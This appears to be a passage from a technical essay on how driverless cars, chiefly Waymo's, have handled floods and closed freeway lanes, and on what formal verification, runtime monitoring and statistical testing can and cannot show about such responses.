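Waymo's cars have also been too cautious. In early May, one stopped on an Austin road because of water that human drivers in the next lane crossed without difficulty, according to witnesses cited by Traffic Technology Today.

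### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo described a third group of failures in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The filing doesn't break down the seven cars by cause. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, told CBS News that he remembered construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car "sped up" (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis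 from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

This time Waymo changed the driving software as well as the operating limits. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Slowing down protects workers even if the software has not yet detected whether the car is in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone. It began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June.

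The correction did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway service in its other markets.

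It is unclear whether the old fault remained or a new one had appeared. Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over entries into closed lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 such entries and reports that the cars were to stay off freeways until Waymo had a final fix. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the other recall issued that day concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

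### Stopping in the wrong place

On 18 November 2026, San Francisco had its wettest weather for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had been tracking the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. According to the mayor, at least five of the remaining cars still became stranded in flooded streets.

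At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manholes on Oak Street and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that avoided the worst of the flood by stopping in front of the water, but blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use.

A passenger elsewhere in the city wrote that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling. Another passenger's car stopped at a flooded junction. After half an hour of failed attempts to move it, Waymo's staff remotely got it into the right-hand lane. It is unclear from news reports whether staff steered the car or gave it a path to follow. It is also unclear whether the five stranded cars had driven into water or stopped short of it.

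Waymo suspended its Bay Area service shortly after 11. When forecasters expected more storms the following week, it paused the service in advance, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote. An early pause keeps cars out of floods if the floods are forecast, but it leaves the cars' own response to water untested.

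### Where the responses failed

The earlier distinction between perception and decision separates some of these cases but not all of them:

| Case | Did the car recognise the problem? | What was wrong with the response? | Did having a fleet make it worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 2023 | It detected a crash but misjudged the type | It moved when it should have stayed still | No |
| Power cut | Yes | The wait for confirmation was too long | Yes, through the backlog and blocked streets |
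| San Antonio | Yes, at least as a possible danger | It slowed but did not stop | No |
| Phoenix ramps | No | It drove on as if the ramp were open | Several cars made the same error |
| Bay Area lanes, May | Unclear for each car | In some cases, other hazards took priority | Several cars made the same error |
| San Francisco flood | Apparently, where cars stopped or pulled over | Some stopped where they blocked others | Probably, through blocked lanes and busy support lines |

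Better recognition would have helped in Phoenix, but it would have done nothing for the queue during the power cut.

A safety analysis of one car can miss the power-cut failure. In a decision table like the one for the flooded road, "stop and ask" would look safe in every row, because the table has no column for what the other cars are doing. A team could add the number of cars already waiting as a fact about the environment. It could also write a separate hazardous scenario for the fleet, such as many cars stopping on the same main road while ambulances need it.

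Shared software creates a different problem for fleets, because many cars can make the same mistake. Five cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix on one day, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another. Human drivers misread signs too, but they don't share software. On the other hand, Waymo could restrict its whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio flood, which nobody could do with human drivers.

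### Why rules for puddles and floods conflict

A rule against stopping for puddles prevents the needless stops in the earlier decision table, and a rule for stopping at floods keeps the car out of deep water. The two rules conflict because the car can't measure depth perfectly, so both apply to some dark patches on the road.

Suppose the car estimates that the water is too deep with probability *p*. Let *F* be the harm from driving into a flood and *S* the harm from a needless stop. Stopping is then the better choice when

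*p* > *S* ÷ (*S* + *F*)

If driving into a flood is 99 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 1%. On a fast road with traffic close behind, a needless stop might be five times as harmful as before. If nothing else changes, the threshold rises to about 4.8%. A car that estimates a 3% chance of deep water would stop on the quiet street but keep driving on the fast road.

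That would fit the San Antonio defect, which affected faster roads, but Waymo has not given this as the reason. The calculation also leaves out that a flood is more dangerous at higher speed, which brings the threshold back down. A storm changes the figures again, because deep water becomes more likely and a stopped car does more harm when it may block one of the last open lanes.

A car that slows down as a compromise between the two rules still has to stop at the last place where it can, unless it has positive evidence that the water is shallow. The San Antonio car apparently did no more than slow down. Similarly, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a Waymo at a school bus on 22 September 2025 slowed to 5 mph and then went on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

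A firm end point would make the car stop more often, which could be a problem for passengers like the one whose taxi pulled over more than ten times. To reduce needless stops without entering more floods, the car needs better information about water depth, such as the map of road heights mentioned earlier. It also needs to choose where to stop, since a car on Oak Street could have waited somewhere other than the shallowest lane.

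### What these cases cannot show

None of the accounts records how often Waymo's cars responded well to floods or closed lanes, so they don't provide a failure rate. Five stranded cars on the morning of 18 November would be a failure rate of 10% if the fleet met deep water 50 times that morning, but 0.1% if it met deep water 5,000 times. The flood recall figure of 3,791 does not help either, because it counts every vehicle with the defective system, and the filing describes only one of them entering a flood.

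Successes rarely become public, because people seldom post videos of a taxi turning round before a flooded dip. The 7,000 dark signals are an exception, but Waymo published those successes without saying how many cars got stuck. Waymo has called the November freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV saw a recurring pattern. Without a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly, outsiders can't test either description.

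Human drivers also got into difficulty in the same storm. Barmann notes that firefighters in San Francisco rescued two people from cars stranded in floodwater. A fair comparison between Waymos and human drivers would need to include how many of each got stuck and how many of each were on the road.

The public accounts also contain very little of what investigators would need to reconstruct a decision. The San Antonio filing reports what the car detected and roughly what it did. It leaves out the estimated depth, the options the car evaluated, and the rule or score used to choose among them. By comparison, federal investigators published a second-by-second timeline of the Tempe crash. Passengers and bystanders mostly describe only how the car moved.

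Waymo's prominence in these cases is weak evidence that its cars are worse than others, because it has a large fleet and operates where recall filings are public and many people film the street. Other operators have also had trouble. In August 2025, a driverless taxi operated by the Chinese company Baidu fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside, according to press reports, which contained little about the car's decisions.

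### Does a low crash rate settle the matter?

Waymo often answers criticism by citing its overall safety record. According to Potter, the company claims that its cars have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes causing injuries over their driverless miles than human drivers.

These are the company's own figures. Waymo researchers have also published comparisons in a peer-reviewed journal, including one in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles. Peer reviewers check the method, but Waymo still collects the mileage data and does the analysis. Critics such as the engineer Philip Koopman have argued that the fleet has not driven enough miles to establish how its fatal crash rate compares with that of human drivers.

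When Waymo pauses its service for a storm, its record excludes those hours, while many human drivers stay on the road. Unless the human benchmark is adjusted for weather, part of the difference between Waymo and human drivers may come from when the cars drive rather than how well they drive. Pausing service is a real safety measure, but it does not show that the cars can cope with a flood.

Even a fair comparison of injury rates would mostly measure performance in familiar conditions, because almost all journeys take place in them. That is useful evidence for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human driver on a dry afternoon, despite a few stranded cars. But dangerous responses to unplanned conditions barely affect an injury rate when nobody is hurt. The San Antonio car was empty, and Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the November closures on Route 101.

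Suppose driverless taxis met deep water on one trip in 10,000 and responded badly every time. At half a million trips a week, that would be 50 bad responses. If by luck nobody was hurt, the injury-crash rate would not change.

A more relevant figure would be the share of encounters with deep water in which the car stopped before entering and did not block the road. Waymo could probably produce at least part of this figure, since its flood filing shows that it can find out afterwards whether a car had detected the water.

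## What can mathematical proof show about the responses?

Field records cover only the floods that cars have already encountered. Engineers can use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program, or a model of a system, has a stated property in every case the model allows. They can apply it to the program that chooses what a car does at a flooded road, to the car's next movement, or to a neural network that interprets its camera images. The results hold only under assumptions that differ between these uses.

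### Checking every combination of beliefs

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) separates the program that makes decisions from the software that controls movement. The decision program is a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are the information it has about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing.

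The agent follows plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. For example, the goal of getting past a dip in the road could trigger a plan whose condition is that the car believes the dip is flooded and the turning is open. The action would be to take the turning. A separate component, the abstraction engine, converts sensor data into beliefs. It could convert an estimated depth of 30 centimetres into the belief "flooded".

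A model checker is a tool that explores every possible execution of a program or model. Dennis and colleagues used one called AJPF, which runs the agent's own code. Each time the agent acts, AJPF tries every combination of beliefs that could arrive next and follows what the agent does. It needs no model of rain or traffic because it allows any combination. In a cruise-control example, the combinations included a driver braking and accelerating at the same time, which a faulty sensor could report.

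Suppose a small flood-response program has three beliefs: the lane ahead is flooded, the turning is open, and a remote assistant has cleared the car to proceed. The car uses the first rule that applies:

| Rule | What the car believes | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An assistant has cleared it to proceed | Continue |
| 2 | The lane is flooded and the turning is open | Take the turning |
| 3 | The lane is flooded | Stop |
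| 4 | Anything else | Continue |

The engineers want to prove that if the car believes the road is flooded, it never chooses to continue:

□(**B** flooded → ¬**A** continue)

Here □ means "at every moment", **B** "the car believes", → "if … then", ¬ "not", and **A** "the car takes the action".

Three yes-or-no beliefs give eight combinations. The property fails in the two where the car believes both that the lane is flooded and that an assistant has cleared it. The checker then reports a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks the property:

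1. The car waits at a dark traffic light. An assistant clears it to proceed, and it continues under rule 1.
2. The car reaches the dip and detects deep water. It now believes that the lane is flooded, but it still holds the belief that it has clearance.
3. Rule 1 applies before rules 2 and 3, so the car continues into the water.

A reviewer could easily approve each rule separately. The engineers can fix the program by restricting rule 1 to cases where the car does not believe the lane is flooded. When they run the checker again, the property holds for all eight combinations.

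The engineers still have to choose the property carefully. A car that never moved would satisfy this one, so they should also check that the car eventually continues when the road is clear. If the program had a separate "slow" action, a car that slowed down and drove into the flood would satisfy the property too. That is roughly what the Waymo car did in San Antonio. To rule it out, the engineers have to forbid every action that takes the car into the water.

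### What researchers have checked

Dennis and colleagues applied the method to software for small groups of satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite had thrusters along three axes and could switch a thruster to a second fuel line if the first one broke. The researchers had already tested the software in simulation, where another program introduced hardware failures, and on physical models in a laboratory.

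Model checking still found situations that the software did not handle. In one, the satellite had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it received news of another broken thruster. In another, a repaired thruster broke again. The researchers added plans for these cases and checked properties of the improved program, including the following:

| Property, in plain words | States explored | Time |
|---|---|---|
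| With no thruster failures, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| If any thruster can fail, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| If only the x thruster can fail and repairs work, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min |
| The lead program never believes it has given one satellite two positions | 1,563 | 11 min |
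| If all four satellites respond, the lead program can change the formation from a square to a line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

Most of these results also depend on stated assumptions, for example that the satellite receives a route when it requests one. The third property covers only the x thruster because including the others would have made the check too large. The researchers left out corrupted messages and unknown satellites. They ran the checks on an ordinary laptop of the time and called the technology very slow.

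Cars that travel in a close group, or platoon, were harder to verify. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) reports that AJPF took around 12 hours to check the agent for one following car, and that checking the whole platoon this way was infeasible. One property checked was that the car never starts to change lanes to join the platoon unless it believes the leader has agreed.

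The researchers therefore built a simplified model of a leader and three followers by hand and checked its timing with another tool, Uppaal. The check took less than three seconds. They also proved that the two sets of results can be combined. But Uppaal checked a model, so its result applies to the real cars only if the model matches their software.

A proved property can be weaker than the requirement it came from. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) wrote a safety agent for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. The robot was required to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within five centimetres. AJPF cannot express deadlines, so they proved that if the agent believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped.

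"Eventually" could mean an hour later. The agent's only plan adds the belief "stopped" straight after sending the stop command, so the property could hold even if the brakes failed. Five centimetres is also a small margin. A robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared would need all of it to stop, even if it braked without delay.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge the missing time limit. They supplemented the proof with laboratory tests in which they moved obstacles into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. They also point out that stopping is not always safe, because the robot may stop beside another hazard.

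### From the car's beliefs to the road

Dennis and colleagues say they aim to prove that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, whereas safety proofs usually aim to show that nothing bad ever happens. If the car mistakes the flood for wet asphalt and drives in, it has not violated the property, because it never believed the road was flooded.

To reach a conclusion about the real road, engineers have to add an assumption about perception:

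| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| □(flooded → **B** flooded): whenever the lane is flooded, the car believes it is | Assumed |
| □(**B** flooded → ¬**A** continue): whenever the car believes the lane is flooded, it does not continue | Proved |
| □(flooded → ¬**A** continue): whenever the lane is flooded, the car does not continue | Follows from the other two |

Even the last line is only about the car's choice. Showing that the car stays out of the water requires further assumptions, such as that the brakes work and that the car detects the flood early enough.

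Stating a proof's assumptions can expose some that people would otherwise miss. Dennis and colleagues had a robot search a grid of nine squares for a person trapped in rubble. They proved that the robot would eventually find the person if its sensors and motors worked and the person stayed in one place. The proof fails without the last assumption, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has just left.

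The method has an advantage for unforeseen events because it covers combinations of beliefs that nobody imagined, so nobody has to anticipate a flood arriving while an old clearance is still in force. Ten yes-or-no beliefs give 1,024 combinations at each step, and the checker goes through them automatically. The earlier decision table for ten facts had over four million rows because it also listed the real state of each fact and four options for every combination. The checker leaves out the real states, and the program determines which option the car takes.

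But every belief needs a symbol in the program. Like the earlier flood table, the flood program has none for a road that has washed away under shallow water. If the program had a broader belief, such as "the road surface ahead is unconfirmed", the proof would apply to anything that led the abstraction engine to set that belief, including causes the engineers never considered. It would still not show that the engine sets the belief when it should.

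This kind of proof can also fail to reveal an error in a calculation. In the cruise-control example, Dennis and colleagues proved that the car accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They relied on a separate proof by Loos and colleagues that keeping such a distance prevents collisions. Suppose a programmer forgot the first term of the following-distance formula given earlier, the distance covered at the current speed before the driver or software reacts. At 72 km/h, the calculated gap would fall from 40.4 metres to 30.4 metres. The car would believe it was safe with a gap ten metres too short, but the proof about its choices would still be correct.

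### Verifying each movement before the car makes it

Engineers can check a decision program before the car is sold, but they cannot check every arrangement of traffic in advance. In online verification, the car checks its planned movements as it drives.

Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff (2020) describe such a method in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*. They aim for "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. The car repeats these steps:

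1. It calculates every position that other road users could legally reach over the next few seconds.
2. It takes the path proposed by its normal planner and adds a fail-safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop.
3. It checks whether the combined path crosses any of those positions.
4. If not, it starts to follow the proposed path. Otherwise it keeps to the last fail-safe manoeuvre that passed the check.

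A proof by induction shows that the car always has a verified fail-safe manoeuvre available. The car starts with one and accepts a new path only if that path also ends in one. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains this argument for a similar method. The check resembles the Simplex switching rule, but the car makes it for each new path.

The manoeuvre also has to end somewhere that stays safe. *SanDRA* (2025) requires an "invariably safe state", one in which the car can remain indefinitely without danger. A stop just short of rising water would not qualify. SanDRA applies this kind of verification to a large language model's driving decisions. Engineers may not be able to analyse how the model reaches a decision, but the car can reject any decision that would prevent it from reaching an invariably safe state.

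Pek and colleagues tested their method on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when its planner was unaware of other road users. This is strong evidence that the safety check can correct a bad planner, but recorded road users cannot react to what the car does differently.

Predicting every legal movement can make a car too cautious. Suppose it is travelling at 50 km/h near a pedestrian who could walk at up to two metres per second in any direction. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes about 3.5 seconds, in which the pedestrian could walk seven metres. Braking at 8 m/s² halves both the time and the distance the pedestrian could walk. A car that plans gentle emergency stops must therefore leave more room around people or drive more slowly. The 2018 method used 4 m/s² as a compromise.

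The guarantee also lapses when someone breaks a rule that the prediction relies on. If the prediction is based on the assumption that pedestrians will not step into the road, a pedestrian who does may appear somewhere the prediction had ruled out. The software can then drop the rule for that person and make a wider prediction, but it may already be too late to stop. Engineers can drop the rule for everyone from the start, but the car would then slow down for every pedestrian on the pavement. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) checks fail-safe paths against worst-case predictions that somebody still has to define.

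The prediction covers other road users but not the road surface, so the check can keep the car out of a flood only if the car represents the water as an obstacle. Like the Simplex backup, the fail-safe stop relies on an assumed braking rate.

### Checking the world against the proof

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, addresses this dependence on assumptions. Engineers first prove that a mathematical model of the system's controller and physical motion is safe. ModelPlex then uses the proof to derive a runtime monitor, which checks whether the system's behaviour still fits the model. If it does not, the proof no longer applies and the monitor triggers a fallback. The fallback is provably safe only if the departure from the model stays within a known limit.

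Suppose the proof for the flooded road assumes that full braking slows the car by at least 4 m/s². A tenth of a second after the brakes take effect, the car should have slowed by at least 0.4 m/s. If it has slowed by only 0.25 m/s, the monitor can report that the assumption is false.

That report may come too late. In the earlier example of a car at 40 mph, the brakes took effect 40 metres from the water. By the time the monitor detected the weak braking, the car would have about 38 metres left and need about 62 to stop. The monitor would be more useful if the car tested its brakes gently as soon as the road became wet. The car could then slow down before any flood came into view. Engineers would also have to allow for noise in the speed readings, since a monitor that reacted to every small error would trigger constant fallbacks.

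In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea. The system would carry a description of its parts and of the limits within which a regulator approved it, and would check whether it was still within those limits. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reported only 10 times, the system could treat it as faulty and rely on others, but a sensor that reports wrong values at the right rate is harder to detect.

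Neither approach can monitor an assumption that no sensor measures, such as that the road under a puddle is intact.

### What engineers can prove about neural networks

Cars often use neural networks to recognise water, and the agent checker cannot verify these networks. Benjumea and colleagues explain that AJPF does not support probabilities and that belief-desire-intention agents represent image processing poorly. Other tools can prove properties of the network itself, usually that its answer stays the same for every input within a small range.

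As an illustration, suppose a tiny network uses two measurements from an image, *a* and *b*, and reports a flood if this score is above zero:

*s* = 3 × max(0, *a* − *b*) − 0.5

In one photograph of a flood, *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.2. Engineers want to know whether the network still reports a flood if each measurement changes by up to 0.1. The difference *a* − *b* can then range from 0.3 to 0.7, so the score lies between 0.4 and 1.6. The network therefore reports a flood for every input in that range, and engineers don't have to test each one. If the last number in the formula were 1 instead of 0.5, the lowest score would be −0.1, and the tool would find a counterexample at *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3.

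Large networks contain many such "max" units, each of which can be active or inactive. With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks of that size, designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, using a method called Reluplex that rules out many patterns at once. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, although usually for narrow properties like the one above.

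Image networks are hard to verify partly because of their size, but also because nobody has a formula for which images show deep water. The aircraft networks had a handful of inputs with clear physical meanings, such as distance and speed, so engineers could write down what the network should do. For an image network, engineers can prove that the answer does not change when each pixel changes slightly, but a photograph of a different flood at dusk lies far outside that range. The proof also does not show that the original answer was right. If the network labels a flood "wet asphalt", engineers may be able to prove that small pixel changes do not alter that label.

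### Should developers use formal methods with caution?

Hawkins and colleagues advise in SACE that developers use formal methods "with caution" and in combination with testing. They accept that the main advantage of a proof is that it covers every case in the model, while testing can only sample the possible cases. But they question whether the result applies to the real system. Developers have to show that the formal property captures the safety requirement and that the model represents the system and its surroundings well enough.

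The cases above support both concerns. In the nuclear robot case, "immediately" became "eventually", and a flood property that forbids "continue" may still allow "slow". *Assured Autonomy* gives further reasons why formal methods have had limited impact on autonomous systems. These systems work in partly unknown surroundings that can change unpredictably, they may learn unsafe behaviour, and they often share decisions with people.

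Supporters of formal methods accept much of this. Fisher and colleagues say that no finite model can represent the real world accurately, and that both the system and its surroundings will change after approval. But they conclude that greater autonomy calls for stronger checking, especially formal verification. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* suggests concentrating formal methods on the most critical components, such as the one that makes executive decisions, instead of verifying the whole system. It combines formal methods with simulation, physical tests and checks during operation.

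The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Caution is justified when a company claims to have proved that a car is safe, because that claim depends on assumptions about sensors, brakes and other people that no proof can establish. But caution is a weak reason to leave a small decision program unchecked. Model checking found situations that the satellite software could not handle, even though the software had already been through simulation and laboratory tests.

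Developers can also translate the properties into ordinary language, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests, so that people without mathematical training can compare them with the requirements. A highway engineer who read "if the car believes the road is flooded, it never chooses to continue" might ask how deep the water has to be before the car believes this.

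If the engineers add a belief or an action to the program, the old proof no longer covers the changed program, and they need to run the checker again. That would probably take seconds for the small flood program, but it could take another 12 hours for an agent like the one in the platoon.

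## What can testing show about the responses?

A proof applies to a model of the car or to one of its programs, whereas a test can use the whole car on a real road. But when a tester sends a car towards a flood, somebody has to decide whether it responded correctly. If the specification doesn't cover floods, there is no written standard to compare the response with.

### Judging a response that nobody specified

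In software testing, a test oracle is a means of telling right results from wrong ones. An old calculator can serve as the oracle for a new one, but it is much harder to find an oracle for a car in an unforeseen situation. The gaps in specification languages that Harel and colleagues describe make it hard even to state precisely what such a system did.

Testers can check invariants, such as the earlier rule that the car must always be able to stop within the road it has confirmed to be clear and intact. They don't need to know whether the obstacle is a flood or a landslide. This is only a partial answer, because a car that stops in the lane for every shadow would also pass.

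Testers can also compare the car with careful human drivers. UN Regulation No. 157 contains a model of such a driver for situations like another car cutting in, but not for floods. For a flood, a team could show 50 experienced drivers the same simulation the car was given. If 45 of them stop or turn back, driving on is probably wrong. Testers would learn little from an even split. Human drivers may also be too lenient a standard for a car that can measure distance with a laser.

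In a metamorphic test, testers run the same scene twice with one change and check that the behaviour changes only as it should. They need to know how the two responses should relate, but not what either one should be:

| Change to the scene | Expected relation | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| The parked car beside the road is blue instead of white | Same behaviour | The car stops for one colour only |
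| The water is 30 cm deep instead of 10 cm | The car goes no faster and gets no closer | The car slows for the shallow water and crosses the deep water |
| The turning before the dip is closed | The car no longer takes it, and still stays out of deep water | The car drives into the water because its first choice is gone |

A car that drives into the water at full speed at both depths passes the second test. The expected relation can also be wrong, because a vehicle's colour does matter if it marks a fire engine. Testers can therefore find more faults by using these checks together, since an invariant would detect the car that doesn't slow down at either depth.

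### How much do journeys without a failure show?

Once testers can recognise a bad response, they can count how often it happens. If the car responds badly with probability *p* each time it meets deep water, the chance that it responds well *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, so *n* encounters without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 3/*n*. For example, testers need 300 good responses in a row to support a limit of one bad response in 100, and 3,000 to support a limit of one in 1,000.

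Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they matched that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that the cars were safe enough.

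Since then, one fleet has driven distances of that order. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites Waymo's own totals of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. But Waymo gathered those miles largely by carrying passengers, so the public was exposed to the risk while it was still being measured.

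The formula also assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate is constant. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that driving data cluster by route and weather, and that failures can be correlated. For example, 300 cars crossing the same flooded dip in one storm are closer to one trial than to 300 independent trials.

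A software update breaks the second assumption. The same analysis limits its results to the time between significant updates or changes in the operating environment, which can exclude most of the evidence. The pricing study estimates that Waymo's cars drove about 116 million miles in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, and the crash reports for that period list three software versions. If each version drove a third of the distance without a death, the 95% upper limit for a single version would be about 7.7 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly seven times the rate for human drivers. Driving 39 million miles without a death would be too little to rule out a rate that high, but it wouldn't show that the cars are that dangerous.

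A new city weakens the inference too. The crash counts and estimated distances in the pricing study give these rates:

| City | Reported crashes | Estimated million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

Predicting San Francisco's crashes from the Phoenix rate would have given about 105 instead of 254. The true differences between cities are probably smaller than those in the table. The study divided recent miles among the cities in proportion to their total miles since the service began, which gives too few to a newer market such as Austin and too many to Phoenix. The counts also include all reported crashes, even those that other drivers caused.

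However, developers usually have some confidence in an autonomous car before they test it, since nobody would build one without many precautions. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, describes a re-analysis of Kalra and Paddock's problem by its author and colleagues. They asked how much the driving adds to that confidence.

Suppose analysis and earlier tests make a team 90% confident that its car responds badly to at most one flood in 10,000. The team fears that otherwise the rate is one in 100. If the car then responds well to 300 independent floods, the team's confidence rises to at least 99.4%. If the team then installs an update that has a 5% chance of raising the rate to one in 100, its confidence falls to about 94%. The result depends heavily on the starting 90%, which the team has to justify with other evidence.

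### Estimating what has not happened yet

Suppose a company logs 2,000 surprises, meaning events that triggered an alarm or a call for help, and sorts them into types. Flooded lanes may appear 90 times and a loose horse once. If 120 types appear only once, then by the Good-Turing rule, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type is about 120 ÷ 2,000, or 6%.

The rule works because, if one surprise is taken out of the log, its type is missing from the other 1,999 only if that surprise was the sole example. This is true of 120 of the 2,000 surprises, so the next surprise has about a 6% chance of being a new type. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the chance that the rule estimates the "missing probability mass". According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), Good and Turing developed the idea while trying to break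 the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

The 6% is only an estimate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit for it, which the study uses as a baseline for a method of its own. If *f* of *n* events are of a type seen once, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true chance is no higher than

*f*/*n* + (1 + √2) × √(ln(4/*δ*) ÷ *n*)

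If 120 of 2,000 logged events are the only examples of their type, the limit at 95% confidence is about 17%. This limit holds for a single check at a time fixed in advance. A team that checks 20 times as the log grows, and stops when it likes the answer, needs a stricter version, which gives about 21% for the same figures. Even if no type appeared only once, the log would need about 255,000 events to bring the single-check limit down to 1%.

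Both the estimate and the limit assume that the surprises are independent and that future ones will come from the same mixture as past ones. A move from Phoenix to a snowy city would break the second assumption. The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the events. If they split "flooded lane" into dozens of types by depth, light and traffic, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

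A more serious problem is that the rule covers only events that somebody or something noticed. If the car mistakes a flood for wet asphalt and crosses it without trouble, the log may have no entry for it. The estimate also doesn't measure harm. The next new type could be as harmless as a runaway balloon or as dangerous as a collapsed bridge. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* points out that such results apply to all unseen types together, not to any particular one.

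Seeing a type once is hardly enough preparation either. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to types that have appeared fewer than some chosen number of times. If a team wants at least five examples of a type before it trusts the car's response, it can estimate how often the car will meet types with fewer than five, and have the car fall back when it meets one.

### Searching for failures on purpose

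Waiting for surprises is slow, so testers also look for them in simulation. Random scenarios mostly produce ordinary drives. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, instead uses an algorithm to choose the disturbances. On the flooded road, it could vary the depth of the water, the error in each sensor reading, and when the driver behind brakes.

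The algorithm receives a score for each simulated run. The score is high if the car fails and somewhat lower if it only comes close. Every disturbance reduces the score, and less likely disturbances reduce it more. A search method such as reinforcement learning uses the scores to choose the next set of disturbances. Without the penalty for unlikely disturbances, the search would find failures too unlikely to matter, such as those caused by every sensor cutting out at once.

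The penalty is usually based on the logarithm of the probability. If sensor errors follow a bell curve, an error of *z* standard deviations adds *z*² ÷ 2 to the penalty. Suppose the car enters the water after either five errors of one standard deviation or a single error of four. The five small errors have a total penalty of 2.5 and the large one has a penalty of 8, so the search selects the small ones, which are about 245 times as likely under the model. An engineer might have tested only the large error because it looks more dangerous.

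A failure found this way proves that the software can fail in that simulator under those disturbances. Engineers can replay it, find the cause and check the repair. The failure does not show how often it would happen on the road, because the search was designed to find failures. Testers also can't apply the 3/*n* formula to a search that finds nothing, because its runs are not a random sample of drives. The search can only test what the simulator can vary. If no setting removes the road surface under a puddle, the search can't show what the car would do in that case.

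Language models may help to widen that range, because they can suggest situations that engineers did not think to list. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tried this in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, using two models that run on a laptop. The researchers tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in a circular room in the right order while avoiding obstacles. The robot had learned to navigate from 15 million random training scenarios.

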